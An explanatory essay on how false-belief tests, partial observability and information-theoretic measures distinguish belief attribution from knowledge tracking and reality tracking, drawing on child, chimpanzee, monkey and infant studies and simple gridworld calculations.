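# How false-belief tests and partial observability separate belief attribution from behaviour prediction

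## What a false-belief test is and what it is meant to show

In a false-belief test, the person being tested, called the observer, has to predict what a mistaken person, called the actor, will do. The actor sees an object in one place, and the object is moved while the actor is away. The observer watches all of this and must predict where the actor will look.

Psychologists built the test in the early 1980s to measure young children's theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and wishes to others and to predict behaviour from those states. Researchers have since given versions of it to apes, small neural networks and language models. In each case, it is hard to tell whether an observer that predicts well represents what the actor believes or has only learned how actors tend to behave in a given situation, because in ordinary circumstances both lead to the same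 predictions.

### Sally, Anne and the marble

Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, staged the best-known version of the test with two dolls. The experimenter first checks that the child knows which doll is Sally and which is Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is gone, Anne hides the marble in her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where she will look for her marble. A child who points to the basket passes, and one who points to the box fails.

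The experimenter also asks two control questions, about where the marble really is and where it was in the beginning. A child who missed the move would point to the basket and seem to pass, but would get the first control question wrong. The second identifies children who point to the box because they have forgotten that the marble was in the basket, and who would otherwise seem to lack a theory of mind.

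The participants were 27 typically developing preschoolers with an average age of about four and a half, 14 children with Down's syndrome, and 20 autistic children with an average age of nearly twelve. Each child saw the story twice. The second time, the marble ended up in the experimenter's pocket, so there were now three places to point to. Every child answered every control question correctly. On the question about Sally, 23 of the 27 preschoolers (85%) and 12 of the 14 children with Down's syndrome (86%) passed both times, compared with 4 of the 20 autistic children (20%).

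All 16 autistic children who failed pointed to where the marble really was, which was the box on the first run and the pocket on the second. This rules out guessing and a preference for one location. An observer who predicted Sally's behaviour from the marble's real location, as if she knew it, would make the same errors.

Baron-Cohen and colleagues had simplified a design that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983. In its familiar version, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue box and goes out, and his mother moves it to a green one. According to their abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's database entry *Theory of Mind*, Wimmer and Perner tested children aged three to nine on two such stories and passed only those who pointed to the original location in both. None of the three- to four-year-olds passed, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six-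 to nine-year-olds. Forgetting explains little of this, since children in the middle group had forgotten the original location in only about a fifth of the cases where they answered wrongly.

The groups were small. *Social Cognition Paradigms ex Machinas* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2021), a review of such experiments, lists 36 children for the main version and 92 for a follow-up, so one child could shift an age group's figure by several points.

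Wimmer and Perner also continued the story so that Maxi, still mistaken about where the chocolate is, wants either to mislead a rival about its location or to tell a friend the truth. If he wants to mislead the rival, his mistake will lead him to name the place where the chocolate really is. Children who had correctly predicted where Maxi would search also got this right 85% of the time. The same belief required opposite answers depending on what Maxi wanted, so these children were not just pointing at the old location out of habit.

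The age at which children pass is still in dispute. Medical Xpress (2021) reported developmental research that puts a reliable understanding of false belief at six or seven, although four-year-olds can answer the Maxi question correctly. On this account, the younger children can give the right answer without having the right grounds for it.

Failure is hard to interpret for a different reason. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, point out that the task demands more than reasoning about beliefs. The child must follow two characters, remember two locations, work out that Sally could not have seen the switch, and understand that the question is where she *will* look, not where she *should*. Three-year-olds also fail a version that involves no beliefs, in which someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to report what the photograph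 shows. Bloom and German also note that three-year-olds and older autistic children both fail the Sally-Anne task, although the two groups are very different socially. So a child who fails may still reason well about other people's minds. Bloom and German take success much more seriously, and say that it would be a major finding if a two-year-old or a chimpanzee passed.

### Where the idea came from

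The false-belief test grew out of work by Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. By this they meant that an individual "imputes mental states to himself and others". They called this a theory because nobody can observe such states directly, and because inferring them makes it possible to predict behaviour.

Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, watched short videotapes of a man in a cage struggling to reach bananas that hung too high, lay outside the bars or sat behind a box. The trainer froze the last five seconds, handed her two photographs, one of which showed the solution, and left the room while she chose. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors came on one problem, in which the man had to unload heavy cement blocks from a box before he could move it. With new tapes, she matched a key to a man locked in a cage, and a burning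 wick to a man shivering beside a heater that wasn't working.

Premack and Woodruff read these choices as a sign that Sarah understood what the man was trying to do. They also considered that she might have been completing sequences familiar from her own life, or choosing what she would do in the man's place. To test the second possibility, they filmed the banana problems with two people. Sarah picked the successful outcome eight times out of eight for her favourite trainer, but only twice out of eight for a man she did not care for, mostly choosing pictures of his mishaps instead. If she had merely been putting herself in the actor's position, she should have made the same choices for both.

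But nobody in these tapes held a false belief, so Sarah could have chosen the right photograph for the scene on the screen without considering what the man believed. In Premack and Woodruff's one completed test of whether she attributed knowledge to others, Sarah chose the correct solution equally often for a four-year-old girl and for a grown woman. They called the outcome indeterminate, partly because the six tasks were so easy that children of about that age can do them all. Their tests of whether she could tell guessing from knowing were still under way.

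In 1978, several philosophers argued that a test of belief attribution needs a case in which the belief is false. The best-known of these replies is Dennett's commentary, *Beliefs about Beliefs*; Bennett and Pylyshyn made the same case that year. By the time *A second look at automatic theory of mind*, a later paper on adults, was published, researchers widely accepted false belief as the "litmus test" for theory of mind. Bloom and German illustrate the reasoning with an example. Suppose there is chocolate in a basket, and a hungry animal, B, is searching for food. Another animal, A, expects B to look in the basket. A may have attributed a belief to B, or A may simply know where the chocolate is and expect hungry animals to go there. Both explanations give the same prediction when B's belief is true, so more cases of this kind would not help to distinguish them. There is reason to think that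 A is relying on B's state of mind, and not on where the chocolate actually is, only if B is mistaken and A still predicts what B does.

NeuroDiving's *An Intellectualist Fossil*, a podcast episode with Dennett as its guest, traces Dennett's idea for the test to an Italian puppet show he watched in 1964. He also concluded from the show that the test should look for spontaneous reactions such as laughter rather than rely on verbal questions, because the answers would be impossible to interpret. Psychologists mostly ignored this second lesson. Wimmer and Perner had children point in reply to a spoken question, and much of Bloom and German's complaint about the demands of the task concerns the use of such a question.

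### Partial observability and the belief state

Sally forms a false belief because she cannot see the basket while she is out of the room. Her situation is an example of partial observability, in which an agent sees only part of the state of its world. Unless stated otherwise, the term refers here to what the actor can see. The observer in a false-belief test usually sees everything.

Computer scientists study this condition in gridworlds, simulated boards on which agents move from cell to cell. Michelson and colleagues reviewed 21 tasks from research on children and animals, aiming to rebuild them as gridworlds. One advantage they cite is that the experimenter can state exactly what a simulated agent perceives and quantify what it believes, which nobody can do for a child or a chimpanzee.

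In a simple example, a corridor has five cells, with a red ball at the left end and a blue cube at the right end. The actor wants the ball, but must first spend a turn picking up a token in the middle cell. It sees only its own cell and the cells directly beside it. It starts in the second cell from the left, where it can see the ball, and steps to the middle, where it can see neither end. While it picks up the token, the ball and the cube trade places (a swap event), which the actor cannot notice. The actor then goes left to get the ball.

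A belief state puts the actor's position into numbers. It is a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, computed from what the actor has seen and done. In the corridor only two states matter, "ball left" and "ball right", because the actor always knows where it is itself. After each turn the belief state changes by this rule:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here b is the belief state before the turn, and b′ is the belief state after it. The actor takes an action, a, and then gets an observation, o. The world may have been in state s before the turn and may be in state s′ after it. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world passes from s to s′ when the actor does a. O(o | s′, a) is the probability that the actor observes o if the world is in s′ after the actor does a. Σₛ sums over every possible earlier state, and ∝ ("is proportional to") means that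 one still has to divide the results by their total so that they sum to 1.

The actor updates its old belief to account for whatever might have changed, then gives more weight to the states that fit what it now sees. For example, it might assume a one-in-ten chance of a swap on every turn.

| Turn | What the actor does and sees | Where the ball is | Probability the actor gives to "ball left" |
|---|---|---|---|
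| 0 | Stands in the second cell, sees the ball | Left | 1 |
| 1 | Steps to the middle, sees neither end | Left | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 |
| 2 | Picks up the token, sees neither end | Right, after the swap | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 |
| 3 | Steps left, sees the cube at the left end | Right | 0 |

On turns 1 and 2, the view from the middle cell is the same wherever the ball is, so O has the same value for both states and only T can change the belief. On turn 3, the actor sees the cube where the ball used to be. O is then zero for "ball left", so all of the belief moves to "ball right".

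After turn 2 the actor gives 82% to the wrong end of the corridor. This is not quite Sally's case, because a false belief in these tests is a definite belief that does not match the world. Sally corresponds to an actor that puts the chance of a swap at zero, so its probability for "ball left" stays at 1 while the ball is at the right. On turn 3 this actor sees something it had held to be impossible. Every term in the rule is then zero, and the update fails because it would require dividing by zero. An actor can recover from a mistake only if it had allowed at least a small chance of making it. Ignorance is a third case, in which an actor that never saw either end and has no reason to favour one gives each state 0.5.

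The calculation uses only what the actor saw and the actor's estimate of how often swaps happen, not the fact that a swap took place. To get the same numbers, an observer must therefore work out what the actor could see and leave out its own knowledge of the swap.

### When a correct prediction is evidence of a represented belief

Whether a correct prediction shows that an observer represents an actor's belief depends largely on what counts as representing one. On the standard view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), a mindreader must at least represent attitudes such as believing and wanting, represent their contents, and grasp how the attitudes fit together. A child who reasons about Sally in this way represents two contents, "the marble is in the box" and "the marble is in the basket". The child accepts one, assigns the other to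 Sally, and uses the one assigned to Sally to predict where she will search. Belief attribution means predicting an actor in this way, keeping the content of its belief separate from the observer's own view of the world. It need not involve words or explicit probabilities.

Other strategies can also produce correct predictions, and they ask less of the observer:

- Reality tracking is predicting an actor from the true state of the world, as if the actor knew it, and it breaks down when a change out of the actor's sight makes belief and world call for different actions.
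- Knowledge tracking, also called factive mindreading, is representing only whether the actor knows a fact and not what it believes instead, which would fit the finding of Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) that chimpanzees understood knowledge and ignorance but not false belief.
- A behaviour rule is a link from observable cues to actions with no mental state in between, such as "agents go where they last looked at food", and Heyes (2014), in *Animal mindreading*, considers reliance on such cues at least as likely an explanation of the animal results published since 2000 as mindreading.

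## How a hidden change makes belief and world state predict different actions

When an actor's belief is true, as in Bloom and German's example of the chocolate in the basket, an observer can predict the actor's action equally well from the belief or from the state of the world. How much the two predictions differ depends on what changes out of the actor's sight and how often.

### Why full observability leaves the question open

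Under full observability, the actor always sees the whole state of its world, so its beliefs match the facts. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), a paper on training AI systems with human feedback, formalizes this for a person who watches a sequence of events and assigns a probability to every sequence that might have occurred. If the person sees everything, the sequence that did occur gets probability 1 and all the others get 0.

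An observer that predicts from the belief and one that predicts from the state of the world therefore start from the same information on every trial, so running more trials cannot tell them apart. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem. Data can distinguish two explanations only if the explanations predict different data in at least one situation.

Information theory gives a way to measure how much room there is for a difference. Let Y be the place where the actor goes, B the place where it believes the item to be, and S the place where the item really is. The conditional mutual information between Y and B, given S, is

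I(Y; B | S) = H(Y | S) − H(Y | S, B)

H(Y | S) is an observer's uncertainty about the actor's choice when the observer knows where the item is. H(Y | S, B) is the uncertainty that remains when the observer also knows where the actor believes it is. The difference, measured in bits, is how much learning the belief reduces uncertainty about the choice for an observer who already knows the state of the world. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources* (Quillien and Taylor-Davies, 2026) uses a quantity of this form to work out which information about an actor is worth an observer's effort.

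Under full observability, B equals S on every trial, so learning B after S doesn't reduce uncertainty about Y, and I(Y; B | S) = 0. This is true even for a clumsy actor that often goes to the wrong place, because its belief predicts its mistakes no better than the world state does.

After a hidden change, knowing what Sally believes improves a prediction of her action even when the world state S is already known. Suppose the marble is moved from the basket to the box on two trials, and Sally sees the move on the first but is outside on the second. S is the same at the end of both trials, but she goes to the box on the first and to the basket on the second. An observer who knows only that the marble is in the box can't predict where she will go without also knowing what she believes. Once the observer knows where Sally thinks the marble is, its real location adds nothing to the prediction.

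For belief and world state to predict different actions, something relevant has to change out of the actor's sight, and the actor has to act before it finds out. If the actor looks away from a box and nothing happens to the box, its belief stays true. *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* (2024) shows that a study can easily lack such hidden changes. People who worked with a robot answered questions about the state of their surroundings. The study compared their answers with the true state and with a belief state that the robot computed from what it knew each person had seen. The scores were almost identical because people usually noticed the relevant changes soon after they happened. The belief-based model averaged only 55% to 75%, but hidden changes accounted for little of the shortfall.

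The observer also needs somewhere to store a B that differs from S. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) illustrates this with memo, a programming language for models of how people reason about one another. In one program, a friend has to guess what is in a candy box that contains a pencil. The command "thinks" creates a second variable for what the friend believes is in the box, and the program predicts that the friend will guess candy. A reduced version of the language has no such command. The closest substitute is "knows", which connects the friend directly to the observer's own variable, so the program predicts that the friend will guess pencil.

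### Ignorance, false belief and accidentally true belief

Ignorance and false belief are easily confused with a third condition, in which the actor misses a change that happens to leave its belief true. For example, someone might take an apple out of a box and later put it back without the actor seeing. Philosophers call this a Gettier case because the actor has good grounds for a belief that is true only by luck. Many would deny that such a belief counts as knowledge.

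An observer that records only whether an actor knows a fact would not distinguish ignorance from false belief. In an example from *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026), a formal account of how observers attribute mental states, Sam does not know that a bag contains popcorn, either because she has never come across the bag or because she thinks it contains chocolate.

Tests with an ignorant actor help rule out reality tracking. An observer using that strategy expects the actor to go straight to the item, but an ignorant actor might look anywhere. These tests can't separate knowledge tracking from belief attribution, because an observer using either strategy can't predict where the actor will look.

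A false belief about an item's location separates belief attribution from knowledge tracking and reality tracking. Belief attribution predicts that the actor will search where they last saw the item. Knowledge tracking gives no reason to favour that place over any other, and reality tracking wrongly predicts that the actor will search where the item is now.

When an actor's belief is accidentally true, reality tracking and belief attribution both give the right answer, but knowledge tracking fails. Quillien and Taylor-Davies explain that when the apple is moved out of the box without the actor seeing, an observer who tracks only knowledge stops treating the actor as knowing where it is. Putting the apple back does not restore the actor's knowledge, because the actor does not see that either. The observer therefore cannot predict where the actor will look, although the actor will go to the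 right box.

Barone, Wenzel and colleagues (2022), in *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?*, showed how much an ignorance condition can change the interpretation of a result. They tested 81 children aged about three or four. A hungry toy bear was about to come down one of two slides, each leading to a box, and the child could catch it by holding a sieve under the correct slide. Food was always put in one box and then moved to the other. The bear saw both events, only the first, or neither.

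When the bear had seen everything, 77% of the children looked first towards the box with the food, compared with 43% when it had a false belief and 51% when it was ignorant. The last two figures did not differ reliably, so the drop from 77% to 43% does not show that the children were following the bear's belief. They seem to have registered that the bear had missed something without working out where it would go instead. Children held the sieve at the full box 79% of the time for the informed bear, 46% for the mistaken bear and 65% for the ignorant one. Here the last two figures did differ, but the difference came from a preference for the full box when the bear was ignorant, which neither belief attribution nor knowledge tracking would predict.

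### An example with three boxes

We can count how often each strategy succeeds in a simplified version of Quillien and Taylor-Davies's task. The actor watches an item go into one of three closed boxes. Then, with probability 0.05, the item is reassigned to a random box while the actor is not looking, possibly the same box it was already in. The actor goes to the box where it last saw the item, and the observer, who has seen everything, has to predict which box that will be.

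The item moves in about 30 of the 600 trials. In 10 of these, it ends up where it started, so the actor's belief is true by accident. In the other 20, the belief is false. The table gives the expected number of correct predictions.

| Strategy | No move (570 trials) | Moved, same box (10 trials) | Moved, different box (20 trials) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality tracking | 570 | 10 | 0 | 580 (96.7%) |
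| Knowledge tracking | 570 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 580 (96.7%) |
| Belief attribution | 570 | 10 | 20 | 600 (100%) |

Reality tracking is right whenever the item is where the actor thinks it is, which has a probability of 0.95 + 0.05 × 1/3, or about 96.7%. An observer using knowledge tracking notices that the actor missed a move, treats the actor as ignorant and gives each box a probability of 1/3. If the observer has to name a single box, it will be right on about a third of the trials with a move.

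An observer can therefore average 96.7% accuracy and still be wrong about every actor with a false belief. The average also doesn't distinguish reality tracking from knowledge tracking, because both are correct on 580 trials, though not the same 580. A researcher has to score the 20 false-belief trials separately to see the difference.

The same numbers show why an observer that learns from examples may have little reason to learn about beliefs. Training typically adjusts a network to reduce its average error, and false beliefs occur on only one trial in 30. With no information at all, the uncertainty about which of the three boxes the actor will choose is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Suppose that a network learns that the actor goes to the item's real location 96.7% of the time. That leaves

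0.967 × log₂(1/0.967) + 2 × 0.0167 × log₂(1/0.0167) ≈ 0.24 bits.

This is also the value of I(Y; B | S) here, because the belief determines the actor's choice. If the network also learns to detect whether the actor missed a move, the uncertainty falls to 0.05 × 1.58, or about 0.08 bits. The network needs the content of the actor's belief only to remove this last twentieth of the original uncertainty. A network with spare capacity may still learn that content, but it can predict very well without it.

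The incentive depends on how often hidden changes occur. If the item moved on every trial, reality tracking would be right only a third of the time, and I(Y; B | S) would rise to the full 1.58 bits. False beliefs become even rarer if the actor often misses the placing as well. In Quillien and Taylor-Davies's main simulations, the actor sees the placing only a fifth of the time, which gives one false belief in 150 trials. Swap events were somewhat more frequent in the gridworlds of *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018), with a probability of 0.1, but the actor could see some of them.

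### Why two boxes are too few

The usual Sally-Anne test has only two hiding places, a basket and a box. An observer can therefore pass it by following the rule that an actor who did not see the marble move will look in the wrong place. Sally did not see the marble move to the box, so the observer eliminates the box and picks the basket, without considering where Sally thinks the marble is.

Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind*, argue that many four- and five-year-olds pass in this way. An observer using this rule expects an actor who doesn't know to be certain to fail, whereas an observer tracking knowledge, as in the three-box example, expects that the actor might go anywhere, including to the right place by luck. Tests about the contents of a box have the same flaw. If a sweet box contains a pencil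 and the child has to choose whether a newcomer will say "sweets" or "a pencil", there is again only one wrong answer.

With a third location, attributing a false belief to Maxi and merely expecting him to go wrong no longer lead to the same prediction. In the version that Fabricius and colleagues describe, Maxi puts his chocolate in cupboard A and watches his mother move it to B. He then leaves, and she moves it to C. An observer who attributes a belief to Maxi will predict that he looks in B, and one who relies on reality tracking will predict C. An observer who only expects Maxi to go wrong has no reason to prefer A or B, so should pick each about half the time.

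This works only if A and B are equally noticeable. In 2003, Josef Perner and a colleague found that children in three-location tests almost never chose the irrelevant place. Fabricius and colleagues repeated the experiments seven times with small changes to the staging, and got very different results. In one version of the location task, 10 of the 11 children who avoided the object's true location chose the place where the character had last seen it. In another version, only 1 of 14 did. Children who simply expect the character to go wrong could produce this variation by choosing whichever empty place stands out more. But because the results vary so much, a single three-location experiment is weak evidence in either direction.

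In Baron-Cohen and colleagues' second run, the marble went into the experimenter's pocket, so there were again two wrong places, the basket and the empty box. If all the preschoolers had been following the rule that Sally will look in a wrong place, about half should have chosen the box, yet the great majority passed both runs. This counts against the rule as an explanation of their success, unless the basket stood out because Sally had just put her marble there.

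### The controls a sound test needs

The table shows where an observer using each strategy would expect the actor to go. The item starts in box 1, and the actor sees it placed there except in the "never informed" condition. If a cell lists several boxes, the observer has no reason to prefer one of them.

| Condition | Where the item ends up | Reality tracking | Knowledge tracking | "Did not see, so goes wrong" | Belief attribution |
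|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No move | Box 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Seen move | Box 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Unseen move | Box 2 | 2 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 3 | 1 |
| Unseen removal and return | Box 1 | 1 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | 1 |
| Never informed | Box 2 | 2 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Unseen move, no third box | Box 2 | 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 |

With three boxes, the unseen move separates belief attribution from the other three strategies, but only over several trials. An observer that expects the actor to make a mistake will choose box 1 half the time. It would get five trials in a row right about 3% of the time, and an observer guessing among all three boxes would do so about 0.4% of the time. The "never informed" condition detects an observer that has only learned to choose an empty box whenever the actor has missed something.

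One competing behaviour rule, "the actor goes where it last saw the item, and anywhere if it never saw it", makes the same predictions as belief attribution in every row, so more trials of these kinds would not exclude it.

The no-move and seen-move conditions are useful even though all four strategies agree on them, because they catch other problems. An observer that always chooses the item's first location will pass the unseen-move condition but fail the seen-move one. These conditions also help to interpret failure, as research on rhesus monkeys shows. In *Probing Nonhuman Primate Errors on False Belief Tasks*, Royka, Horschler and colleagues tested 419 monkeys in three studies, using an apple that moved between two boxes and a third box that it never entered. Monkeys tend to look longer at something they did not expect. In the first two studies, the experimenter missed the apple's last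 move, and the monkeys looked about equally long whichever box he reached into, including the one the apple never entered.

In the third study, the experimenter saw every move, and the monkeys looked longer when he reached into the irrelevant box. They could therefore follow the scene and had expectations about an informed actor, which counts against the possibility that the set-up simply confused them. Royka and colleagues conclude that the monkeys may keep no record of what an actor saw once the scene has changed without his knowledge, and so make no prediction about what he will do.

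It also matters whether the actor leaves the room in the control conditions. In the table, an actor who saw the last move still counts as having seen it, even after a short absence. Fabricius and colleagues attribute a stricter version of the rule to children. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025) explain in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* that the actor's return makes the child assess the scene afresh. The child reasons that the actor can't see the object now, so the actor doesn't know where it is and will go wrong. A child who reasons like this will wrongly predict failure for an actor who watched the move, went out and came back.

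The seen-move control is therefore more informative if the actor leaves and returns in that condition too. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, point out that reality tracking then gives the right answer only for an actor who saw the move, and the stricter rule only for one who did not. If the same story includes one actor of each kind, neither of these simpler strategies gets both right.

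## Tracking what an actor knows instead of what it believes

Knowledge tracking gives no useful prediction when an actor has a false belief, but it is much less demanding for an observer than belief attribution. Suppose Alice and Bob are in a room with an apple on the table. Alice already has her own mental picture of the room, including the apple. She can track what Bob knows by tagging the apple in that picture to show whether he is aware of it. But she needs a second picture to track what he believes, because he might think the fruit is an orange. Quillien and Taylor-Davies, who use this example, point out that storing someone else's full picture of the world could take as much memory as storing one's own.

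With tags alone, Alice can record whether Bob knows about the apple, but not that he thinks it is an orange. Westra and Nagel (2021) think this difference explains why people are slower and worse at reasoning about beliefs than about knowledge. As deAlwis (2025) summarizes their proposal in *SSPP 2025*, someone who attributes knowledge links the other mind to an existing representation of the world, while someone who attributes a belief has to build and maintain a separate one.

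### What to store when capacity is limited

Quillien and Taylor-Davies, whose paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the Royal Society B* in May 2026, worked out what an observer should store about an actor if it cannot store everything. Their task, which the three-box example simplified, has four variables:

- B is the box where the item first goes, chosen at random.
- A is 1 if the actor sees the item go in, and 0 if not.
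- D is 1 if the item is then reassigned to a random box without the actor seeing, and 0 if it stays put.
- S is the box where the item ends up.

The actor then chooses a box, Y. If A is 1 it goes to B, apart from the occasional slip, and if A is 0 it picks at random. The observer sees A, D and B, which together make up its input, X. It compresses X into a summary, Z, and predicts Y from Z and S. The best summary solves this problem:

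maximize I(Y; Z | S) subject to I(X; Z) ≤ C

I(Y; Z | S) is the conditional mutual information from the previous section, with the summary Z in place of the belief. I(X; Z) is how much information about the scene the summary retains, and C is the observer's capacity. Information theorists call this an information bottleneck problem.

Tracking S takes the observer no extra effort, because it would track the item anyway, perhaps to eat it. Quillien and Taylor-Davies assume that evolution, development or learning has already found a good summary, and that the animal uses this summary rather than solving the equation itself.

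The main simulations have three boxes. The actor sees the item go in 20% of the time, and a reassignment follows 5% of the time. Observers with little capacity store information about A and D but almost none about B, the content of the belief. Their summary has, in effect, two states. If the actor saw the placing and missed nothing afterwards, the observer treats it as knowing and expects it to go to S. Otherwise, the observer treats it as ignorant and expects that it could go to any box. Only observers above a certain capacity store B.

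Some arithmetic shows why B is a poor use of limited capacity here. Assume that the actor never slips. It knows where the item is with probability 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, so a summary that records only whether it knows costs

0.19 × log₂(1/0.19) + 0.81 × log₂(1/0.81) ≈ 0.70 bits.

Without the summary, the observer can work out that the actor will go to S 46% of the time and to each other box 27% of the time, which leaves 1.54 bits of uncertainty. With the summary, the observer has no uncertainty in 19% of trials and the full log₂ 3 bits in the rest, for an average of 1.28 bits. The summary therefore reduces uncertainty by about 0.25 bits.

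The table gives the same calculation for two richer summaries. It also covers a second world, in which the actor sees the placing 80% of the time and half of all items are reassigned.

| What the observer stores | Cost, switches rare | Gain, switches rare | Cost, switches common | Gain, switches common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the actor knows | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Whether the actor knows, plus B if it missed a switch | 0.80 | 0.27 | 2.16 | 1.05 |
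| B whenever the actor saw the placing | 1.04 | 0.27 | 1.99 | 1.05 |

Storing every belief takes about 50% more space than storing knowledge when switches are rare, and it increases the gain by less than 0.02 bits. When switches are common, it takes about twice as much space but makes the gain 2.5 times as large.

The middle row is a hybrid strategy that uses beliefs only when knowledge isn't enough. It predicts as well as storing every belief, but uses fewer resources only if switches are rare. Accordingly, the simulated observers with high capacity came close to the hybrid where switches were rare, but where switches were common they stored B for most actors who had seen the placing.

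Knowledge tracking was the best strategy for low-capacity observers mainly when unseen switches were rare and the actor had a low to intermediate chance of seeing the item go in. False beliefs are uncommon under these conditions, because an actor can only have one if it saw the placing and missed the switch. Adding more boxes also favours knowledge tracking, because the number of possible beliefs grows while a tag still has only two values. Knowledge tracking did not emerge in control simulations where representing S also used up the observer's capacity, because a tag saves capacity only if the picture it attaches to uses none.

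Quillien and Taylor-Davies then gave their simulated observers the standard tests. A low-capacity observer predicted an informed actor's behaviour correctly and thought an ignorant one might go to any box. When the actor had a false belief, the observer spread its prediction almost evenly over the boxes. It made almost the same prediction when someone removed the item and put it back without the actor seeing, which left the actor's belief accidentally true. An observer with no capacity did better in that case, because it always favours the item's real location.

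This failure is typical of knowledge tracking. Quillien and Taylor-Davies cite experiments of this form in which chimpanzees and rhesus macaques did not reliably predict what the actor would do, although they succeeded in closely matched cases where the actor knew. Human adults also show signs of the hybrid strategy. They answer questions about what someone knows at least as fast as questions about what the person believes. If they worked out the belief first and then checked it against reality, questions about knowledge should take longer.

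The model fits young children less well. Three-year-olds who fail the Sally-Anne test usually point to where the object really is, whereas the low-capacity observer is only slightly biased towards that location. Quillien and Taylor-Davies acknowledge that this bias is probably too small to explain the children's errors.

### Chimpanzees competing for food

Early experiments on what chimpanzees understand about seeing and knowing mostly had them beg from humans or follow human hints, and usually found little evidence of such understanding. Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, suspected that the problem was testing them with helpful humans, since chimpanzees normally compete for food. So the researchers had a low-ranking chimpanzee compete for food with a dominant one.

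The two animals waited in cages on either side of a third. An experimenter placed a piece of fruit in the middle cage behind one of two cloth bags, on the side that only the subordinate could see. The subordinate watched everything, including whether the dominant's door was open. There were two test conditions, each with a control in which the dominant saw everything:

- An uninformed dominant did not see the fruit go in.
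- A misinformed dominant saw it go behind one bag, but did not see the experimenter move it to the other.

The experimenters kept the dominant's door shut until the subordinate had touched the floor of the middle cage. With this head start, the subordinate could not simply react to what its rival did. A head start every time might have made the subordinates overconfident, so in some extra trials the experimenters released both animals together, with the fruit in plain view.

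In each test condition, eight of the nine subordinates got more of the fruit when the dominant lacked accurate information than in the matching control, and none got less. Subordinates also held back more often when the dominant was informed than when it was uninformed. Six of seven animals held back more often from an informed dominant than from a misinformed one, but this difference was not statistically reliable.

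In a second experiment, Hare and colleagues replaced a dominant that had seen the hiding with one that had not, and the subordinates adjusted their behaviour. In the terms used here, their tags belonged to particular individuals. In a third, the subordinates had to choose between two pieces of fruit, only one of which the dominant had seen being hidden, and they showed no consistent preference. Hare and colleagues attribute this failure to the changed nature of the competition.

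The misinformed condition resembles a false-belief test, but a subordinate can succeed in it without attributing a false belief. *Social Cognition Lecture 04*, a set of lecture notes on this research, explains that it is enough for the subordinate to think that the dominant did not come across the food and so will not be able to get it. (A behaviour rule about who was facing the food might be enough too.)

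A subordinate that attributed beliefs would also expect a misinformed rival to head for the wrong bag and an uninformed rival to try either, so the fruit should seem safer to it when the rival is misinformed than when the rival is uninformed. Hare and colleagues compared each condition with its own control, which does not test for that difference. They left open whether their tests should be interpreted in the same way as verbal tests given to children.

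By 2008, Call and Tomasello had concluded that chimpanzees understand what others perceive and want, but that there was no evidence they understand false beliefs. Later studies of where great apes look have reopened that question.

### Infants' expectations about a mistaken person

The best evidence against knowledge tracking in infants came from measuring how long they look at events, since they tend to look longer at things they did not expect. Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) tested 15-month-olds this way. In one condition, a person put a toy watermelon into one of two boxes, and while she was hidden behind closed doors, the toy slid across to the other box. When she came back, the infants looked longer if she reached into the box that held the watermelon than if she reached into the empty one.

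An infant who attributed a false belief to the actor would be surprised if she reached into the box where the object now was. An infant who tracked only what she knew would have no expectation and should look equally long whichever box she chose. With two boxes, though, an infant who expected her to choose wrongly because she had missed the move would also be surprised by a correct reach.

Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007) measured where two-year-olds looked before a person acted. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) describe the design in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*. A woman sits behind a panel with two windows, each above a box. A puppet hides a ball in one box. A light and a sound then signal that she is about to act, and she reaches through the window above that box. In the test film she turns away at some point and the puppet takes the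 ball off the screen, so the ball's real location gives children no reason to look at one window rather than the other.

This film had two versions. In one, the actor saw the ball move from the left box to the right before she turned away. In the other, she saw it only in the left box, and it moved to the right after she turned away. A child who always looked at the ball's last hiding place would be correct in the first version and wrong in the second. Most of the 20 children in the analysis, ten per version, looked at the correct window.

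Kampis and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, repeated it with the original films and 160 children in Copenhagen and Budapest. After they excluded children for inattention and procedural errors, 90 remained. Only 49 of these (54%) looked at the correct window in the last practice film, where the woman knew where the ball was. In the test, 22 of those 49 (45%) looked at the correct window, which is no better than chance.

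The practice result makes the test result hard to interpret. If children don't look ahead to what an informed person will do, we can't learn how they understand beliefs from their failure to do so for a mistaken person. Kampis and colleagues acknowledge this, and conclude only that the 2007 result should no longer serve as evidence of belief attribution at this age. They suggest that the original practice film may also have failed to pick out children who were predicting the action. In 2007, 20 of 31 children passed it, but if all 31 had looked at random, at least 20 would have passed about 7% of the time.

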